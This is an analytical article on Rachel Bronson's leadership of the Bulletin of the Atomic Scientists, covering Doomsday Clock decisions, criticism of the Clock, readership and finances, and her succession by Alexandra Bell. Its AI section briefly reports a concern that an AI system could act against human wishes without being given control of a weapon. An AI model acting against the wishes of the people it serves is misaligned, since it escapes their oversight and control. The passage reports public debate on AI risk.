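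The following year, Bronson and the board differed in tone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), the board called Trump undisciplined and disruptive, and said recent American actions had worsened a breakdown in international order. It also described North Korea's tests in detail, including one of a missile with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres. Bronson's preface deplored "reckless language in the nuclear realm" without naming anyone.

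When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people asked whether the Clock would move. Bronson told The Walrus that the Bulletin could change the time at any point but had chosen not to because its previous decision already accounted for the rising tension. Eleven months later the board moved the hand ten seconds, largely because of the war. The two decisions are compatible if the danger grew during 2022, as the board said it had. But they also show how much the time depends on which dangers the members think they have already taken into account.

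### Passing two minutes

Rabinowitch had set the Clock at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs. It had never been closer to midnight when the board met in Chicago in November 2019. Latiff recalled that members discussed the arguments for and against moving it closer, and that some asked whether their colleagues understood what they were doing. After a debate, the members were satisfied that they did.

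In Washington on 23 January 2020, Bronson announced the new time, which the Bulletin now expressed in seconds. For the first time, members of The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, took part in the announcement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020) sets out the board's reasons. Governments had ended or undermined several arms control treaties in a year, talks between the United States and Russia had almost stopped, and a UN climate meeting had produced few concrete plans. The board called disinformation a "threat multiplier", meaning it made the nuclear and climate dangers harder to deal with.

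In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020), the board called the security situation more dangerous than at any time in the Cold War, citing leaders who were rejecting the negotiations and institutions that could protect civilisation over the long term. The world had far fewer nuclear weapons in 2020 than in the 1980s, so the comparison depends on giving great weight to the loss of these restraints.

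Bronson called the moment "a true emergency" that left no margin for error or delay. Brown warned that hostility among the great powers made a nuclear blunder more likely. He also mistakenly told the audience it was 100 minutes before doomsday, and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, corrected him. According to NPR (2020), he replied that his mistake showed why there was a problem.

That week China had confirmed that a new coronavirus was spreading between people, and one board member arrived late from meetings about it. The board had settled the new time before the outbreak was known, so the pandemic did not influence it.

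Bronson later compared the setting to the two-minute warning in American football, a break in play two minutes before the end of each half. She wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019* that teams make decisions differently after the warning and every second matters. She wanted political leaders to show the same urgency. The comparison is slightly misleading because players cannot turn back a football clock, while the Doomsday Clock can go back, as Bronson often said. She reminded De George that the hand had once moved from two minutes to 17, after the Cold War, and said it could happen again.

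### Is the Clock more than a publicity device?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), dismissed the Clock as a political stunt. He quoted a founder's stated aim of "scaring men into rationality" and argued that the Clock's time was not based on any objective measure of security. His example was that the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, but at five minutes in 2007, a much calmer year.

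Rabinowitch answered this kind of objection by saying that the Clock was meant to show basic changes in a continuous danger, not each rise and fall in international tension. A crisis that lasted less than two weeks could therefore pass without moving the hand. This is a reasonable defence of the 1962 setting, but it doesn't supply the missing measurement.

Alex Barasch similarly criticised the Bulletin in *Slate* for neither explaining its method nor trying to quantify it. He also thought keeping humanity on permanent high alert helped neither policy nor science. In 2016, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute objected that the clock combined a "grab bag" of threats into a single time, which he feared could paralyse people.

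Bronson largely conceded the criticism about measurement by calling the Clock's setting a judgment. She defended the Clock as useful, and at a University of Chicago event in February 2024 she called it an "entrance ramp" to hard subjects that, in her view, are designed to keep the public out. Brown was blunter in the 2019 annual report, where he imagined critics calling the Clock "just a gimmick" and asked how else anyone could convey the seriousness of the moment to politicians, billionaires and media owners who carried on as if nothing were wrong.

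Neither reply helps if the alarm discourages people. Pinker argued that it might, in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, citing a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that they should therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. The critique rejects Pinker's phrase "drumbeat of doom" as misleading. The survey shows that pessimism and resignation go together, but not that warnings such as the Clock cause them.

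Bronson knew that the Clock frightened some people. She told Esquire that some messages she received began "You're scaring my kids!", while others thanked the Bulletin for admitting that things were going badly. In *Message from the President and CEO*, she wrote that the Bulletin's campaign to turn back the Clock was "not driven by panic". Her evidence for the Clock's value was mostly the attention it drew. That attention shows that people noticed the warning, which is necessary for her purpose, but not that any government changed its policy as a result.

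### Artificial intelligence

A newer criticism is that the board is too relaxed. Shapira (2026), who interviewed the board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, asked why the board did not treat rogue AI as the most urgent threat.

The Bulletin discussed AI before ranking it with nuclear weapons and climate change. According to The New York Review of Books, AI became one of the Clock's concerns in 2015, the year Bronson arrived. By 2018 the board was warning about weapons that could decide to kill without human supervision.

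Bronson's remarks on AI are few and mostly brief. In 2021 she complained to De George that arguments about new technologies divided people into unquestioning adopters and implacable Luddites. She wanted the Bulletin to lay out the debate for readers, and thought people would get the most from a technology only if they were honest about its risks.

The board treated AI at length in January 2024, when it kept the Clock at 90 seconds. Starkey (2024), in *Make No Mistake*, the Bulletin's press release, summarises its concerns:

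- AI could spread disinformation and so prevent governments from dealing with nuclear risks, pandemics and climate change.
- Language models might help people without much expertise to obtain and use biological weapons.
- Armed forces were using AI more and more, and autonomous weapons were a particular worry.
- Putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity".

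The board welcomed the European Union's proposed rules, an executive order from President Joe Biden and a new UN advisory body, but called such measures "only tiny steps". At the announcement, Bronson said AI raised questions about how to control a technology that could "improve or threaten civilization in countless ways", according to the university's student newspaper, Chicago Maroon (2024).

Two weeks later, at the February event, she said AI had "the potential to be really dangerous" but that the board was "not yet convinced that it is an existential threat". Chicago Maroon reported that Holz agreed, because the level of the threat was so uncertain. But he regarded disinformation, which AI could make worse, as an existential threat.

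Bronson was describing the board's position here, and it is unclear how far she shared it. Her summary is consistent with the January statement if the board saw the danger in giving AI control of nuclear weapons rather than in AI itself. That reading doesn't address Shapira's concern that an AI system could act against human wishes without anyone having put it in charge of a weapon.

Her last comment as head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists appeared after she had left, in its *2024 Annual Report*, which she signed as former president. She wrote that advances in AI promised both harms and benefits and were coming much faster than the ability to regulate them, but she did not say what regulation she wanted.

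When the board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025, it cited the growing use of AI on the battlefield and in social media. Holz discussed the military uses again that July in an interview with Letson (2025), *Is AI Pushing Us Closer to Nuclear Disaster?*. Bronson has since written about AI mainly in terms of energy and geopolitics, as in her November 2025 article on the US-Saudi summit.

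## How did the Bulletin change under her, and who succeeded her?

In its staff biography of Bronson, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits her with increasing its audience by 500% and doubling its staff and budget. Tax filings confirm the budget claim and make the staff claim plausible. The audience claim is harder to check because the biography gives neither a starting figure nor a unit of measurement.

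### Readership

A 500% increase would mean six times as many readers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2017* compares that year's website traffic with traffic in 2016, Bronson's first full year in the post. Later annual reports continue the series.

| Year | Visits or visitors | Page views |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.9 million visits | About 2.8 million |
| 2017 | 2.8 million visits | 4.3 million |
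| 2019 | 2.8 million visits | 4.3 million |
| 2020 | 4.5 million visitors | 7.4 million |
| 2024 | Not given | Almost 7 million |

A page view is one page loaded. A visit is one session, which may include several page views. A visitor is one person, or in practice one browser, who may visit many times in a year. Page views grew by about 60% from 2019 to 2024. Comparing the 2.8 million figure for 2019 with the almost 7 million page views of 2024 would wrongly suggest growth of about 150%, because the 2019 figure doesn't count page views.

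In its report for 2019, the Bulletin called the 2.8 million both visits and visitors. They were probably visits, because its *Annual Report 2020* describes that year's 4.5 million visitors as a 95% increase, which implies only about 2.3 million visitors in 2019.

Page views in 2024 were about two and a half times those of 2016, so a sixfold rise since 2015 would mean they more than doubled in 2016 alone. That is possible, since Sinclaire (2017) described readership in 2016 as record-breaking. The Bulletin may also have counted its social media followers, and its Facebook likes rose by 126% in 2017.

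The growth was uneven. In 2018 Lee Francis, the outgoing chair of the Governing Board, told the Bulletin that it was a time of "unparalleled growth", but website traffic fell that year and only regained its 2017 level in 2019. Readership in March 2020, early in the pandemic, was more than triple that of a year earlier, and an article by Matt Field, an associate editor, on whether the virus could have leaked from a laboratory drew more than 360,000 views. The editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, called 2024 another record year, but the 2020 figure was higher unless the Bulletin had changed how it counted.

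The magazine seems to reach fewer libraries than it once did. The Bulletin claimed more than 15,000 institutions in 2015 and more than 10,000 in 2019, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report* gives 7,500 libraries. These counts are not strictly comparable, but a university often has several libraries, so switching from institutions to libraries should have raised the number. Some real decline is therefore likely, though none of the figures shows how many people read the magazine. In September 2020 the Bulletin relaunched the magazine with software that made it easier for individuals to subscribe. Magazine income rose from about $166,000 in 2016 to $220,000 in the year to June 2024, barely more than inflation.

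### Staff and money

The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Bulletin Of The Atomic Scientists* provide a more reliable baseline. In 2014, Kennette Benedict's last full year in charge, the Bulletin spent $1.19 million. In the year to June 2024, the last full financial year under Bronson, it spent $2.85 million, or 2.4 times as much. Adjusted for inflation, spending rose by a little over 80%.

Total salaries nearly tripled over the same period, from $0.59 million to $1.71 million, which is consistent with twice as many staff earning higher pay. Siviq's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a summary of the next year's tax return, lists 21 employees. Without a 2015 head count to compare, the payroll is the best evidence for the claim that the staff doubled.

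The Bulletin's own accounts for the year to June 2024 show larger totals, with revenue of $3.45 million and expenses of $3.67 million. Both include the estimated value of donated services, mostly the work of unpaid writers. This adds $0.78 million to each total without changing the balance. Another $0.85 million of the revenue came from earlier grants that the Bulletin could now spend. Without those two items, it had $1.82 million of new income and $2.89 million of costs.

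Even with the earlier grants, the Bulletin ended the year $215,000 short. It covered the gap with $348,000 set aside from previous years and, after small adjustments, reported an operating surplus of $123,000.

American accounting rules partly explain this reliance on old grants. A donor's firm promise counts as an asset from the day it is made, so a nonprofit must record a whole multi-year grant as revenue at once, even if it will receive and spend the money over several years. In the 2017 annual report, Bronson gave the example of a two-year grant of $500,000, which appears as $500,000 in the first year and nothing in the second, although the organisation spends it fairly evenly over both.

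New foundation support was $4.23 million in the year to June 2022, $0.20 million the next year and $0.42 million the year after. The Bulletin also published figures adjusted for when it could use the money, which fell less sharply, from $1.63 million to $0.99 million and then $0.85 million. The accounting rules therefore explain the sudden drop, but foundation money still shrank by almost half in two years.

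Bronson acknowledged the problem in the accounts she signed as former president, writing that a major funder had changed its priorities and that the Bulletin would have to replace that support and renew its grants for work on biological risks. She did not name the funder. In 2018 the Bulletin had published her thanks to two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, and she may have been referring to MacArthur's 2021 announcement that it would stop funding nuclear policy work.

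The Bulletin's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) fell from $4.61 million in June 2022 to $2.57 million in June 2024, and to $1.82 million a year later. Bronson's successor, Alexandra Bell, ran the Bulletin for the last five months of that final year, having inherited a payroll that new grants no longer covered. In the 2025 annual report, she called the finances secure and stable. That is fair for the short term, but at the latest rate of loss the reserves would last less than three years. They were still more than four times the $0.41 million the Bulletin had when Bronson arrived.

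### Her main projects

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced that Jerry Brown would become its executive chair while he was still governor of California. The post was unpaid, and he would serve alongside the three board chairs. He brought political experience and easy access to the press. After the Doomsday Clock announcement in January 2020, he and Bronson visited the Washington bureaus of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

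Contributions more than doubled to $2.19 million in 2019, Brown's first year, then fell to $1.48 million in 2020. Multi-year grants distort these totals, so the totals do not show how much he helped with fundraising. He still held the post after Bronson left.

In November 2016, Bronson discussed the planned museum exhibit in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*. The exhibit, "Turn Back the Clock", opened at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry in May 2017. It used personal stories and pop culture objects to explain the Clock, and asked visitors to vote on questions about global risks. The museum scheduled it to run until June 2018, and the Bulletin put an interactive version online in April 2020.

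Independent evaluators interviewed visitors in early 2018. One visitor found the message encouraging because it showed people "how we have to make changes". The Bulletin published only a selection of the answers, which is not enough to show whether the Clock motivates or discourages people.

Bronson also tried to reach younger people. In 2017 Bulletin writers began contributing regularly to *Teen Vogue*, and she wrote an article for it herself. Voices of Tomorrow, the Bulletin's series for new writers, published 27 authors that year. The series' annual prize, the Rieser Award, began in 2015 and was worth $1,000 in 2019. Haven Coleman, a leader of the American school strikes over climate change, won that year for an essay written with three other young activists. The essay drew more than 80,000 page views.

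The series and the prize continue, but the readership has not become younger. People under 35 made up 53% of the website's audience in 2017, about half in 2019 and 2020, and 46% in 2025.

Work on biological risks grew most after the pandemic began. In March 2020 the Bulletin and *The New Yorker* jointly published an investigation by Elisabeth Eaves into the safety of American biodefence laboratories. The large grants of 2022 paid for more of this work. By 2025 the Bulletin listed biological threats as one of its four main subjects, separately from other disruptive technologies. The subject has therefore outlasted the first round of grants, though Bronson's warning about renewing them applies to it most directly.

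In 2015 Bronson aimed to do more in the Middle East and Asia, with mixed results. In 2017 the Clock appeared in an exhibition at the Himalayas Museum in Shanghai, and the Bulletin hired Duyeon Kim, a specialist on Korea, as a columnist. Starkey (2024) announced in July that Manpreet Sethi of the Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian think tank, would join the Science and Security Board. The board had had an Indian member before Bronson came, the physicist Ramamurti Rajaraman. For the Middle East, her own field, the annual reports highlight articles on Iran's nuclear programme but no comparable project. About half of the website's readers were outside the United States from 2017 to 2020, and this share did not grow, so foreign readership grew only as fast as the total.

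### The succession

On 16 May 2024 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) told its newsletter readers that Bronson would step down at the end of the year. She said that she was committed to a successful change of leadership and that her successor would have the tools to take the Bulletin further.

In November, a week after the American elections, the Bulletin honoured her at Conversations Before Midnight, its main fundraiser of the year. About 250 people attended, and the event raised $225,000. The columnist and novelist David Ignatius was the main speaker.

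Bronson stayed a month longer than planned, which kept her in office for one more Clock announcement. The former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the physicist Robert Socolow unveiled the new time, 89 seconds to midnight, on 28 January 2025 at the US Institute of Peace in Washington. The Bulletin named Bell president and chief executive on 3 February.

Bell had spent much of her career in arms control, a field Bronson had entered from outside. According to Portside's *It’s 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job*, a repost of Katrina Miller's interview for *The New York Times*, Bell joined the State Department under President Barack Obama and worked on winning ratification of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. From 2017 to 2021, she was senior policy director at two arms control groups, the Council for a Livable World and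 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, according to the Women's Media Center's *Alexandra Bell*.

Bell then returned to the State Department as a deputy assistant secretary. For the last two years of the Biden administration, she led the American delegation to the P5 Process, in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. Before joining the Bulletin, she had appeared in one of its videos to criticise the first Trump administration's inconsistent treatment of Iran and North Korea.

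Bronson's experience was in research, publishing and running think-tank programmes, and she had advised governments but not worked in one. Their different backgrounds show in how Bell ranks the dangers. Bell told Miller that an American or Russian missile can hit any target on Earth in about 33 minutes, whereas climate change is a longer-term problem. "If we get the nuclear problem wrong, nothing else matters," she said. But she also argued that the two are connected, because conflicts over a changing climate could draw in countries with nuclear weapons.

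### The Bulletin under Bell

Bell has kept most of what Bronson left. Mecklin is still editor-in-chief, and the Science and Security Board still sets the Clock. Like Bronson, Bell wants to bring more people into a discussion that experts dominate. She told Miller that the discussion should include people from places like her hometown of Tuxedo, North Carolina, which has no traffic lights. Hurricane Helene dropped 40 inches of rain on her parents' house there in two days.

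The clearest change is the increase in events. The Bulletin held at least one webinar a month in 2025 and increased its number of programmes by 160%. Videos of its events drew more than 55,000 views, 16 times as many as in 2024. Bronson had started a monthly series during the pandemic, but the size of the increase suggests that events had become much less frequent by the end of her tenure. In December 2025 the Bulletin also marked its 80th anniversary with its first printed issue since 2008.

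New recruits have strengthened the Bulletin's nuclear expertise. The Bulletin's *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board* (July 2025) quoted Bell calling Hruby the equivalent of a "number one draft pick". Hruby had just finished running the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads.

Under Bell, the Bulletin has also addressed artificial intelligence. Its November 2025 fundraising event was a debate on whether AI is an existential risk, and the speakers included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in one of the anniversary essays, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) summarised in its newsletter, that the Bulletin was well placed to be an independent voice on the science, risks and governance of AI.

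The first Clock announcement since Bell took over came on 27 January 2026, when the board moved the hand from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board called for limits on nuclear arsenals, less burning of fossil fuels, international guidelines on AI and agreements between governments on biological threats.

Bronson remains a senior adviser to the Bulletin and has written for it about Saudi Arabia and its neighbours. She is also the Lester Crown Nonresident Senior Fellow for Energy and Geopolitics at the Chicago Council.
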